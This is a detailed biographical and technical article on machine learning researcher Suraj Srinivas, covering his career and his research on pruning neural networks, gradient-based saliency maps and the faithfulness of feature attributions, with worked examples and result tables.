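# Suraj Srinivas: career and research on explaining neural networks

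## Career from Bangalore to Bosch, and early work on smaller networks

Suraj Srinivas is a machine learning researcher who mainly studies how to explain the behaviour of neural networks and how to tell whether an explanation is right. Srinivas trained in Bangalore and Switzerland, spent more than two and a half years as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, and has been a research scientist at Bosch Research in Sunnyvale, California, since November 2024. The Bosch job is in computer vision for autonomous driving, and Srinivas has continued to do research on explanation alongside it.

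A neural network that classifies photographs takes in many thousands of numbers, the brightness of each pixel, and outputs a score for each possible label, such as "dog" or "bus". It computes these scores through millions of multiplications and additions whose settings come from training rather than a programmer's rules, so nobody can simply read off the reason for a score. But anyone with access to the network can change one pixel slightly and measure how fast the score changes. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the "dog" score by 0.03, the rate is 3. The input gradient is the full list of these rates, one for each input number. A computer can calculate the whole list in one backward pass through the network, without changing any pixels.

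The input gradient is the simplest way to produce a feature attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it mattered to an output. For images, researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. Feature attributions are a type of post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's behaviour that someone produces after training, for a model not designed to be readable. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) distinguish post-hoc explanations from models simple enough for a person to follow the decision logic directly.

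The calculation behind a saliency map always produces a map, which tends to look convincing even when it is wrong. If the map for a photograph of a dog is brightest on the dog's face, but the score really depends on the grass behind it, a viewer would be misled about the model. Much of what Srinivas has published since 2019 concerns how to check an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model actually does. In *Research themes*, Srinivas names this check as an aim of the work on feature attribution, along with finding out which parts of an input drive the output.

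### Career

Srinivas earned a bachelor's degree in electronics and communication engineering at PES University in Bangalore (2010 to 2014, according to Srinivas's CV). Srinivas's early work was in imaging rather than machine learning. It began with a summer at the Indian Institute of Science, working on compensating for camera jitter, followed by an internship at Tonbo Imaging, putting image-processing algorithms onto a reprogrammable chip for a thermal camera. The computer science bibliography dblp lists two papers by Srinivas from 2014. One is on a gesture-operated remote control, and the other, written with Aniruddha Adiga and Chandra Sekhar Seelamantula, is on reconstructing pictures from a camera whose shutter flutters during the exposure.

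Srinivas then did a master's by research at the Indian Institute of Science from 2014 to 2017, under R. Venkatesh Babu. The thesis, *Learning Compact Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, was about making networks smaller. During these years, Srinivas co-authored work with Akshayvarun Subramanya and Lokesh Boominathan, and wrote a survey of convolutional networks, then the standard type for image recognition, with a larger group from Babu's laboratory.

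In 2017 Srinivas moved to Switzerland for a doctorate at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, and worked at the Idiap Research Institute under François Fleuret. Srinivas's research then shifted from smaller networks to gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret wrote the main papers of the doctorate as a pair, first on transferring gradients between networks and then on gradients as explanations. An early version of the transfer work won a best paper award at a 2017 workshop of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. EPFL gave the 2021 thesis, *Gradient-based Methods for Deep Model Interpretability*, a distinction reserved for the top 8% of theses in electrical engineering. An older CV also lists an internship at Qualcomm AI Research in the Netherlands, from August 2020 to January 2021, where Srinivas worked on smaller networks again.

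The Harvard fellowship ran from January 2022 to August 2024 under Himabindu Lakkaraju. It was the most collaborative stretch so far. Tessa Han, Usha Bhalla, Sebastian Bordt and Dan Ley were frequent co-authors on papers about when attributions deserve trust, and Alex Oesterling and Flavio Calmon joined for work on the concepts inside vision models. A paper with Han and Lakkaraju won the best paper award at a 2022 workshop on interpretable machine learning for healthcare. In 2023 Srinivas taught a Harvard course, Interpretability and Explainability in ML, with Lakkaraju and Jiaqi Ma. Srinivas also helped organise two NeurIPS workshops, "XAI in Action: Past, Present, and Future Applications" in 2023 and "Interpretable AI: Past, Present, and Future" in 2024. (XAI is the usual abbreviation for explainable AI.)

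The second workshop came a month after the move to Bosch. On the CV, Srinivas lists the Bosch topics as vision-language models, which handle images and text together, data curation, and video understanding. On the homepage, Srinivas describes the job as computer vision for autonomous driving, and separately mentions a broad interest in "figuring out what deep models are actually doing". Srinivas's own publication list has no papers on driving or video. The 2026 position paper on explainability, which Srinivas led jointly with Michal Moshkovitz and Lesia Semenova, does carry the Bosch affiliation.

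### Merging duplicate neurons

Srinivas's first work in machine learning was on making neural networks smaller. By 2015 the best image classifiers had tens of millions of weights, the numbers adjusted during training, which made them slow to run and awkward to store on small devices. Pruning means removing neurons or weights from a network while keeping its accuracy. The classic techniques, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon, estimate how much the error would rise if a given weight were removed, which takes training data and a lot of computation. In *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, Srinivas and Babu (2015) instead removed whole neurons, which they chose using only the network's weights.

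A neuron multiplies each input by an incoming weight, adds the results and applies a simple function, commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The next layer multiplies the neuron's output by an outgoing weight.

Suppose two neurons both have incoming weights (1, 2), and their outgoing weights are 3 and 0.5. For the input (2, 1), each neuron computes 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, so together they contribute 3 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 14 to the next layer. Deleting the second neuron would reduce the contribution to 12. Adding its outgoing weight to the first neuron's, which becomes 3.5, restores the contribution to 3.5 × 4 = 14. This works for every input because the two neurons always compute the same value. Srinivas and Babu call the addition the "surgery" step. The example also shows that two networks with different internal structures can compute exactly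 the same function.

Exact twins are rare in a trained network, so the method needs a price for merging neurons that are only similar. Write W<sub>i</sub> and W<sub>j</sub> for the incoming weights of two neurons and a<sub>j</sub> for the outgoing weight of the one to delete. The price is

s<sub>ij</sub> = a<sub>j</sub>² × ‖W<sub>i</sub> − W<sub>j</sub>‖²,

where the double bars mean the ordinary length of the difference. If the neuron feeds several outputs, the method averages a<sub>j</sub>² over them.

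The formula comes from an upper bound on how much a merge changes the network's output. The output changes by a<sub>j</sub> times the gap between what the two neurons produce. For a ReLU or a sigmoid (a smooth S-shaped alternative), that gap can't exceed the gap between the two weighted sums, because neither function's slope is ever greater than 1. The gap between the sums is at most the distance between the two sets of weights times the length of the input. The squared change is therefore at most s<sub>ij</sub> times the squared length of the input. The average squared length is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and the pairs can be ranked without any data.

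Suppose the second neuron's weights change from (1, 2) to (1, 2.1). For the input (2, 1), the original pair now contributes 12 + 2.05 = 14.05. Merging the second neuron into the first gives 14, a squared error of 0.0025. The score for this merge is 0.5² × 0.1² = 0.0025, and multiplying it by the squared length of the input, 5, gives an error bound of 0.0125. Deleting the first neuron and keeping the second would have a score of 3² × 0.1² = 0.09, thirty-six times as high, because the first neuron has the larger outgoing weight. The procedure computes this score for every ordered pair in a layer, makes the merge with the lowest score, updates the table of scores and repeats.

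In practice, Srinivas and Babu had to adjust the measure. Because two neurons can compute the same thing at different scales, the researchers rescaled each neuron's incoming weights to length one and moved the scale factor to the outgoing weight, which a ReLU permits. They also compared the bias, a constant each neuron adds to its sum, separately from the other weights. The adjusted measure worked much better in their experiments, but they offered only a hypothesis for why.

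On a small spam-detection network with 20 hidden neurons, the method took under 0.1 seconds, compared with 7 minutes for Optimal Brain Damage and more than 5 hours for Optimal Brain Surgeon. Its test error also stayed lower than theirs as neurons were removed. The method failed without the surgery step. The next test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a network with 500 neurons in the layer that held nearly all its weights. Before pruning, this network classified 99.06% of test digits correctly.

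| Neurons removed | Share of all weights removed | Accuracy, merging similar neurons | Accuracy, removing neurons with small weights | Accuracy, removing at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 29.81% | 99.09% | 99.05% | 98.63% |
| 300 | 59.62% | 98.98% | 98.63% | 97.81% |
| 420 | 83.52% | 98.35% | 96.50% | 91.37% |
| 440 | 87.45% | 97.99% | 94.32% | 89.25% |
| 470 | 93.47% | 94.18% | 62.06% | 69.82% |

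The choice of method makes little difference for the first few hundred neurons removed, which mostly shows how oversized the layer was. The methods' results diverge once many more neurons are removed.

AlexNet, which had set off the deep learning boom in image recognition, was harder to shrink. Srinivas and Babu used a close copy, CaffeNet, with 60.9 million weights and an accuracy of 57.84% on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories. Removing 9.3 million weights lowered accuracy to 57.68%, and removing 21.3 million, about 35% of the total, lowered it to 55.6%.

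Srinivas and Babu's method needed no data to choose which neurons to remove but, as they acknowledge, still needed data to choose how many. They also proposed a data-free rule for when to stop, which sets a cut-off from the distribution of the estimated effects of removing neurons. On MNIST, the rule gave 440 neurons to remove, a sensible number. On one layer of CaffeNet, it gave about 2,800 of 4,096, and accuracy fell to 48.16%. They therefore tried removing fractions of the rule's number and picked the best result on validation data.

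### Gates, and weights that grow back

Retraining a network after pruning it helped a great deal. Song Han and colleagues shrank AlexNet ninefold with no loss of accuracy by alternating between pruning single weights and retraining. Merging neurons without retraining had shrunk it by a factor of 1.5 and lost about two points of accuracy. Srinivas and Babu next made pruning part of training itself.

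*Learning Neural Network Architectures using Backpropagation* (2015) describes a method that multiplies each neuron's output by a gate, a trainable number between 0 and 1. The gate is rounded to 0 or 1 when the network runs, and a neuron whose gate stays at 0 can be removed. Training adds two penalties. The first is w(1 − w) for a gate of value w, which is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at 0.5, so it pushes each gate towards 0 or 1. The second grows with the number of open gates. Each layer also has a trainable switch that can make its ReLU pass inputs through unchanged. The layer can then be merged with the next one, which makes the network shallower.

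On MNIST this cut a network from 431,000 weights to 40,900 and lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 99.07%. As a control, Srinivas and Babu trained the smaller architecture from scratch in the ordinary way, and it reached 99.14%. The gates had produced a good network size, but the weights they left were no better than those from ordinary training. On CaffeNet, the best trade-off kept 19.6 million of 60.9 million weights, and accuracy fell from 57.41% to 55.90%. In *Generalized Dropout* (2016), the two researchers started from dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, and used Bayesian statistics to derive nearly the same penalties.

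In *Training Sparse Neural Networks* (2016), Srinivas, Subramanya and Babu put a gate on every weight. Rounding the gates gives no useful gradient for training, so they used a common trick and computed gradients as if the rounding step weren't there. AlexNet shrank from 60.9 million weights to 5.9 million, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 56.96%. VGG-16, a larger network, shrank from 138 million to 9.8 million with no loss of accuracy. Storing the positions of the remaining weights roughly doubles the smaller figures. Fine-tuning AlexNet took about 18 hours, compared with about 173 for Han's method.

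It is less clear how much of this the gates achieved. For the two large networks, training began with 95% of the gates in the fully connected layers already shut, leaving open only those on the largest weights. The final sparsity in AlexNet's two biggest layers was 96.5% and 94%. Most of that sparsity seems to have come from keeping the largest weights, with the gates refining the selection.

By the time of the Qualcomm internship, a review by Trevor Gale and colleagues had found that gate methods often do no better than magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights and retrains. In *Cyclical Pruning for Sparse Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022) kept magnitude pruning but identified a flaw in its usual version, gradual pruning, which removes a few more weights at each round. A removed weight is set to zero, and to return it would have to outgrow the smallest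 surviving weight in a single training step. This almost never happens at the small step sizes used in fine-tuning, so early mistakes are effectively permanent.

Their remedy is to prune in cycles. At the start of each cycle, the sparsity target drops to about half its final level so that removed weights can regrow, and then it rises again. This should help only if it matters which weights are removed, and results on a toy problem support that. Srinivas and colleagues fitted linear models with five weights, one of them truly zero, and designed the problem so that magnitude pruning would tend to remove the wrong one. With ten data points, a single round of pruning found the right answer in 4% of runs, while a procedure that lets weights return found it in 44%. With two data points, the figures were 12% and 11%, because so many solutions fit the data that there was no particular mistake to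 correct.

Deep networks behaved the same way. With 90% of the weights removed from ResNet-56, a network for small images, gradual and cyclical pruning both reached about 92.4% accuracy, but with 99% removed, gradual pruning reached 68.20% and cyclical pruning 70.99%. Longer training doesn't account for the gain. On a smaller network, five cycles of pruning raised accuracy from 62.74% to 67.56%, while the same amount of retraining with the pruned weights held fixed raised it only from 63.01% to 64.06%.

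In *Research themes*, Srinivas calls the resulting networks state-of-the-art, which is a bit generous. In the paper's informal comparison on ImageNet, the rival method RigL lost 0.2 points with 80% of the weights removed, while cyclical pruning lost 0.75 with 82.6% removed, though RigL had more than three times as much training. In the same year, Marwa El Halabi, Srinivas and Simon Lacoste-Julien published a method that uses a small number of data points to prune whole neurons, with mathematical guarantees on the result. Pruning without data has meanwhile been extended to newer networks. *RED++* (Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues, 2021) reports results on ResNets, MobileNets and EfficientNets that are competitive with those of methods that use data. *AutoDFP* (2024), which cites the 2015 paper, still relies on similarity, now between the channels of convolutional layers.

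## Doctoral work at Idiap on gradients as explanations

Srinivas's doctoral thesis combines three papers he wrote with Fleuret. They first used input gradients to copy a network, then to explain one. They then asked why gradients should explain anything, and their answer casts doubt on many saliency maps, including their own.

In distillation, a "student" network is trained to reproduce the outputs of an already trained "teacher". *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2018) trains the student to match the teacher's input gradients as well. (The Jacobian is the table of input gradients for all of a network's outputs.) Matching both outputs and gradients is equivalent, on average, to ordinary distillation with a little noise added to the inputs. Suppose the teacher outputs 5 with a gradient of 2, and the student outputs 4 with a gradient of 1.5. If noise shifts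 the input by z, the gap between their outputs becomes 1 + 0.5z, and its square is 1 + z + 0.25z². Because the noise averages zero, the average squared gap is 1 + 0.25σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. The 1 is the usual distillation error, and 0.25 is the squared gap between the gradients. Matching gradients can therefore replace training on many noisy copies, as long as the noise is small. It helps most when data are scarce. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a student with 100 images per category reached 44.92% accuracy when trained on the labels alone, 50.92% when also trained on the teacher's outputs, and 52.43% when gradients were added. With all 500 images per category, adding gradients lowered accuracy from 56.65% to 54.57%.

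### Giving credit to the biases

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, turned to saliency maps. They started from an exact way to split up the output of a ReLU network:

f(x) = ∇<sub>x</sub>f · x + ∇<sub>b</sub>f · b.

The first term multiplies each input by its input gradient and adds up the results. The second does the same for the biases, using the rate at which the output changes as each bias changes. For example, if f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) and x = 3, the value inside the ReLU is 5, which is positive, so it passes through unchanged. The input gradient is 2, so the input term is 2 × 3 = 6. The bias is −1, and raising it slightly raises the output by the same amount, so the bias term is 1 × (−1) = −1. The two terms add up to 5, the network's output.

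The formula works because doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, and any function that scales this way equals its gradient times its input. Networks with biases don't scale this way, but the same rule applies if one treats each bias as the weight on an extra input that is always 1. Practical networks also contain hidden constants, such as the running averages in their normalisation layers, and Srinivas and Fleuret found that these constants were often much larger than the ordinary biases.

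A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a single linear function, weights times inputs plus a constant, within each region. The pair wanted a saliency map to have two properties. *Weak dependence* means the map depends only on a region's weights and constant, so it is the same everywhere in that region. *Completeness* means someone with the map and the input can work out the network's output.

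The input gradient has weak dependence but lacks completeness. The functions 2x − 1 and 2x + 4 both have a gradient of 2, yet at x = 3 they output 5 and 10. The same problem affects any map with one score per feature. For an input with D features, a region's linear function has D weights and one constant, D + 1 numbers in all, while the map has only D. Some different functions must then share a map, and the map can't tell us which output is right. (Strictly, this assumes that the scores vary continuously with the weights. Otherwise one could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits.)

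Integrated gradients, a popular method, has a form of completeness but not weak dependence. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input, and multiplies each feature's average gradient by the change in that feature. The scores add up to the change in output. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a function that equals x<sub>1</sub> + 3x<sub>2</sub> when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores at (4, 4) are 10 and 6, but at (1.5, 1.5) they are 2.5 and 3.5. The ranking flips even though the output is three times as sensitive to x<sub>1</sub> as to x<sub>2</sub> at both points, because most of the line to (1.5, 1.5) runs through the region where x<sub>2</sub> matters more.

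Keeping every input gradient and every bias term gives both properties but leaves too many numbers to look at, so for convolutional networks Srinivas and Fleuret combined them into an ordinary saliency map, FullGrad. Each bias term in a convolutional layer has a position in the image, so they took absolute values, rescaled each layer's maps, enlarged them to the size of the image and added everything up. They acknowledge that FullGrad can't have both properties either, because it has one score per pixel.

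They tested FullGrad in two ways. For pixel perturbation, they blackened the pixels with the lowest scores and measured how much the network's top output changed. A small change suggests that those pixels were unimportant. Other researchers had usually deleted the highest-scoring pixels, but black patches create false edges that confuse a network, and several saliency methods did no better than random deletion in that version of the test. On ImageNet, blackening the pixels FullGrad chose changed the output less than blackening those chosen by plain input gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) or Grad-CAM (which draws a coarse map from a late layer).

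For the retraining test, they deleted the highest-scoring pixels from the CIFAR-100 images and trained a new network on the rest. Deleting the pixels FullGrad scored highest lowered the new network's accuracy the most, which suggests that FullGrad had found the most useful pixels. The paper presents both results as curves and gives numbers only for two further tests on MNIST's handwritten digits. One repeats pixel perturbation, where a smaller change is better. The other deletes pixels to turn an 8 into a 3 and measures how far the network's output shifts towards 3, where a larger shift is better.

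| Method | Output change, 50% of pixels removed | 70% removed | 90% removed | Shift from 8 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.12 | 1.41 |
| Input gradient | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 11.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0.004 | 0.44 | 10.81 |
| FullGrad | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 8.26 |
| FullGrad, keeping plus and minus signs | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 12.93 |

Integrated gradients did best on the perturbation test here. FullGrad was the worst of the real methods at turning an 8 into a 3 until Srinivas and Fleuret kept the signs. It then took the lead, but by a small margin compared with the spread of about 18 to 21 for each method. Srinivas and Fleuret advised choosing the processing steps to suit the test that matters for the application. That is sensible for a practitioner, but it means a good score partly reflects tuning to the test.

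A reviewer suggested the digit experiment. In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2019), the reviewer worried that dropping the signs would produce attractive but misleading maps, as an earlier method, guided backpropagation, had done. The reviewer also noted that other researchers had already given credit to biases, and doubted that weak dependence was desirable, because it lets an explanation change abruptly when the input shifts slightly into another region.

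### Shifting the logits

A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Many saliency methods use the gradient of a single logit, on the assumption that it shows how the network distinguishes that class from the others. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) showed that this assumption can be false.

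Networks A and B below are hypothetical classifiers with two inputs, x<sub>1</sub> for the brightness of a dog's face and x<sub>2</sub> for the brightness of the grass behind it. Network B is network A with 10x<sub>2</sub> − 2x<sub>1</sub> added to both logits.

| | Dog logit | Cat logit | Logits at (1, 1) | Probability of "dog" | Gradient of dog logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2x<sub>1</sub> | 0 | 2 and 0 | 88.1% | (2, 0) |
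| Network B | 10x<sub>2</sub> | 10x<sub>2</sub> − 2x<sub>1</sub> | 10 and 8 | 88.1% | (0, 10) |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and the difference is 2x<sub>1</sub> in both networks, so they give the same probabilities for every input. Neither network uses the grass to decide between dog and cat. But a saliency map of the dog logit would highlight only the face for network A and only the grass for network B. Since the added function could be anything, the gradient of a logit could be anything too.

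Srinivas and Babu's work on duplicate neurons had already shown that different networks can compute the same function. Here the networks' explanations differ too, an early example of what Srinivas later called multiplicity. The argument applies to the original gradient maps of 2013, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and, as Srinivas and Fleuret point out, FullGrad.

Nobody adds such a function on purpose, but ordinary training doesn't prevent it, because the standard loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probabilities. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, showed the effect on a real image network. They froze all but the last layer and shifted that layer's weights by the same amount for every class, which left all predictions unchanged. They then built grids of images from different classes and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the right image. The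 two versions of the network scored 65.7% and 11.9%. When they instead trained the last layer with binary cross-entropy, which scores each class separately and so penalises a shared shift, the maps located objects better across a wide range of networks and attribution methods.

### The hidden model of the data

Logit gradients can be arbitrary, yet in ordinary networks they often highlight the object in the picture. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that a classifier also contains an implicit model of what each class looks like, and that its gradients are interpretable when this model closely matches the real data.

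A classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of label y given image x. A generative model estimates p(x | y), how probable image x is among images with label y. When the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability of "dog" as p(x | dog) divided by the sum of p(x | class) over the classes. Softmax has the same form, with e raised to the logit in place of p(x | class). One can therefore read a logit as the logarithm of a probability density, up to a constant, and its gradient as the direction in which the image would become more typical of the class. Training on labels fixes only the ratios between the classes' densities. Adding the same function of the image to every logit changes how probable each image is overall but doesn't change those ratios.

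To test the idea, Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. One version added a penalty from score matching, a technique for bringing the gradient of a model's log density closer to that of the real data. The real gradient is unknown, but Aapo Hyvärinen had shown in 2005 that one can do without it. Up to a constant, the average mismatch equals the average of

curvature + ½ × (length of the gradient)²,

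where the curvature is summed over all input directions. Both terms depend only on the model. Calculating the curvature exactly is very slow for a large network, so the pair estimated it by adding a little noise to an image and measuring the average change in the logit. Reducing this term encourages the logit to peak at real images and fall off around them. Another version did the opposite and raised the curvature, to make the implicit model worse. The last one penalised only the length of the gradient, which the two researchers had used in 2018 to make networks less sensitive to noise.

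They judged each implicit model by generating images from it. They started from a random input, repeatedly adjusted it along the gradient of a class's logit to increase that logit, and then checked whether a separately trained classifier could recognise the class.

| Version | Accuracy as a classifier | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
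| Gradient-length penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Raised curvature | 74.87% | 16.40% |

None of the images looked realistic, but the penalties changed the implicit model as intended. Unexpectedly, penalising the gradient's length worked better than score matching, and the pair did not explain why. This result partly depends on the settings. In a wider search, one score-matched network reached 85.64% with a classification accuracy of 75.37%. Of the 13 settings that kept accuracy above 70%, 12 beat the ordinary network's 59.47%.

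The quality of the explanations followed the same broad pattern. Srinivas and Fleuret took the pixels with the lowest gradients, replaced them with the image's average value, and measured how accurate each network remained. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks did best, and the one with raised curvature did worst. This comparison isn't quite fair, since the penalised networks may tolerate missing pixels better. The pair therefore used the gradients from all four networks to choose which pixels to replace for the ordinary network. Gradients from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks still did better than the others, including the ordinary network's own.

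That result supports the link between a good implicit model and gradients that find the important parts of an image. But a map from one network scored as a better explanation of a second network than that network's own gradient, so the test may reward finding the object in the image more than faithfulness to the model.

There is also stronger evidence that changing the implicit model has an effect than that ordinary training produces a good one. The ordinary network gave noisy images a higher density than real ones. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that the usual training algorithm might keep gradients small as a side effect, but they didn't test this, and their slides for the paper end with the cause as an open question. They advised practitioners to avoid explanations based on logit gradients, or else to use them only on score-matched or gradient-penalised networks.

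### Using the probability or the loss instead

An obvious way around the problem is to take the gradient of a quantity computed after the softmax, such as the loss. For the label "dog", the gradient of the loss is minus the dog logit's gradient plus the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by their probabilities, so any function added equally to every logit cancels out. In the example above, networks A and B both have a loss gradient of about (−0.24, 0), which correctly gives the grass no weight.

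Srinivas and Fleuret agree that this removes the shift, but they raise two other problems. First, adding a small, rapid ripple to the loss can change its gradient a lot while barely changing its value. For example, adding 0.001 sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by up to 10. Second, when a network is very confident, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, so small random effects of training can outweigh the gradient.

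The ripple argument is much weaker than the logit argument. It applies to the gradient of almost any function, the two networks are only nearly equivalent, and nothing suggests that training produces such ripples. Srinivas and Fleuret go too far in their slides when they extend the claim of arbitrariness to gradients after the softmax. The problem with confident predictions is more practical. Using the difference between two logits would avoid it, and that difference is also unaffected by a shared shift, but the map would then explain only why the network chose "dog" over "cat".

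Lerma and Lucas, in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, compare the advantages and disadvantages of gradients taken before and after the softmax. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) favours post-softmax gradients as more robust. But loss gradients have also produced odd results. When Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022) tested such attributions by covering parts of the input, models could do better on the covered input than on the original (*Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*).

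In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) used four image benchmarks to test the assumption that large logit gradients mark the features that matter for the task. They found that standard networks may "grossly violate" it. This fits the claim that logit gradients don't have to reflect how a network separates classes. But that can't be the whole reason, because the result also held for gradients of the loss.

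Srinivas later revised the hypothesis. A full model of dog photographs would have to describe the grass as well as the dog, but clear gradients mostly show the dog. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) proposed that readable gradients reflect only the "signal", the part of the image that carries information about the label. They directly compared the unusually clear gradients of robust networks with those of a generative model of images.

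## Postdoctoral work at Harvard on when attributions can be trusted

By 2022 there were many attribution methods, and they often produced different attributions for the same prediction. At Harvard, Srinivas first studied why they differed, then worked on changing the network itself to make its attributions more reliable.

### One formula for eight methods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods all do a version of the same thing. Each fits a simple model, a weighted sum of the features, to the network's behaviour around one input, and gives the weights as the explanation. The general formula is

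g* = argmin<sub>g ∈ G</sub> E<sub>ξ ∼ Z</sub> [ℓ(f, g, x<sub>0</sub>, ξ)].

Here f is the network, x<sub>0</sub> is the input to explain, and ξ is a random change to that input, drawn from a neighbourhood Z. The loss ℓ measures how badly the simple model g matches the network after the change. E averages the loss over many changes, and g* is the model with the lowest average loss in G, the class of simple models. The eight methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

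| Method | Change to the input | What the simple model must match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Switch off random features, favouring small changes | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Switch off random features, weighted by a rule from game theory | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Switch off one feature at a time | Drop in output |
| C-LIME | Add random noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Add random noise | Gradients |
| Input gradient | Add vanishingly small noise | Gradients |
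| Integrated gradients | Shrink the whole input by a random factor | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | Shrink the whole input by a factor very close to 1 | Gradients |

LIME fits the formula almost by definition. It multiplies the input by random lists of ones and zeros, records the network's outputs, and finds the weights with the smallest squared error. With added noise and gradient matching instead, the loss is ‖∇f(x<sub>0</sub> + ξ) − w‖², where w is the list of weights. The mean minimizes average squared distance, so the best w is the average gradient over noisy copies of the input, which is SmoothGrad. As the noise shrinks to zero, this average becomes the input gradient at x<sub>0</sub>.

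For example, suppose f = x<sub>1</sub> × x<sub>2</sub> and the input is (2, 3), so the output is 6. The input gradient is (3, 2), which ranks the first feature higher. LIME switches features off, here by setting them to zero, and the four possible combinations give outputs of 6, 0, 0 and 0. If all four count equally, the best-fitting weights are 2 and 2, so the features tie.

Each explanation is more accurate in its own neighbourhood. Raising x<sub>1</sub> by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, which matches the gradient, while LIME's weights imply a rise of only 0.1. Over the four on-off combinations, LIME's model has a total squared error of 12, compared with 36 for a linear model based on the gradient.

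Han and colleagues turned this into a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the largest error that the best single simple model of the network makes on any input. However accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d. To prove this, they find the input where the explanation is most wrong and use the straight line from x<sub>0</sub> to that input as the new neighbourhood. The theorem is fairly weak, because that input may look nothing like x<sub>0</sub>.

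Their experiments show that the neighbourhood also matters in practice. They trained small networks to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 features, explained 100 predictions, and then changed the features that each method ranked lowest. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the input gradient did best. Results on home-equity loan data were consistent with this. Which method does best can therefore depend on the test, which also makes the pixel-blackening results for FullGrad harder to interpret.

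Han and colleagues advise first checking that a method recovers the network's weights when the network is a weighted sum. For f = 2x<sub>1</sub> at x<sub>1</sub> = 3, the input gradient gives the correct weight, 2, but gradient × input gives 6. For continuous features, they therefore recommend the input gradient, SmoothGrad or C-LIME, or a modified version of the two methods that shrink the input. For features that are either on or off, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. None of the eight methods suits features with several discrete values. Within each group, the choice should depend on which neighbourhood matches the changes the user is interested in. However, the check favours methods that measure how sensitive the output is to a feature, and someone who instead wants to know how much x<sub>1</sub> contributed to the output may reasonably prefer the 6.

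The framework leaves out Grad-CAM and Srinivas's own FullGrad. Han and colleagues class both as independent of the model's behaviour, because of the earlier argument about shifted logits.

### Changing the model instead

Choosing a suitable neighbourhood doesn't help much if the network behaves too erratically there for any simple model to fit it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes the stronger claim that, for complex models, local explanations give no tangible information about the decision function unless one can assume that it is robust or simple. Srinivas's next papers were attempts to give networks such properties.

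The first property was low curvature, meaning that the gradient changes slowly as the input changes. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) replaced the sharp bend in each ReLU with a smooth curve, penalised how sharply that curve bends, and limited how much each layer can amplify a change. On CIFAR-100 this reduced average curvature from 271 to 70, or to 25 with an added penalty on the gradient's length, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. Roughly, moving an input by 0.001 can change the gradient by up to 27% at a curvature of 271 and up to 2.5% at 25. In tests with random noise, the gradients of the low-curvature networks were about ten times as stable as those of ordinary networks. Training took 1.6 times as long, or about 3.5 times with the gradient penalty. The method covers convolutional and fully connected layers but not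 the self-attention layers in language models.

### Why robust networks have readable gradients

A stable gradient can still highlight the wrong thing. Adversarial training makes a network robust by training it on images altered to fool it. In 2019, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues reported that the gradients of such networks look much more like the object in the picture, although the networks aren't trained to do this. Srinivas and colleagues proposed an explanation in their 2023 paper linking readable gradients to the signal.

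The explanation uses the data manifold, the small part of the space of possible inputs that contains realistic images. Changing the lighting in a photograph of a dog moves the image along the manifold, while adding static moves it off. A network is off-manifold robust if its output responds much less to changes like static than to realistic changes.

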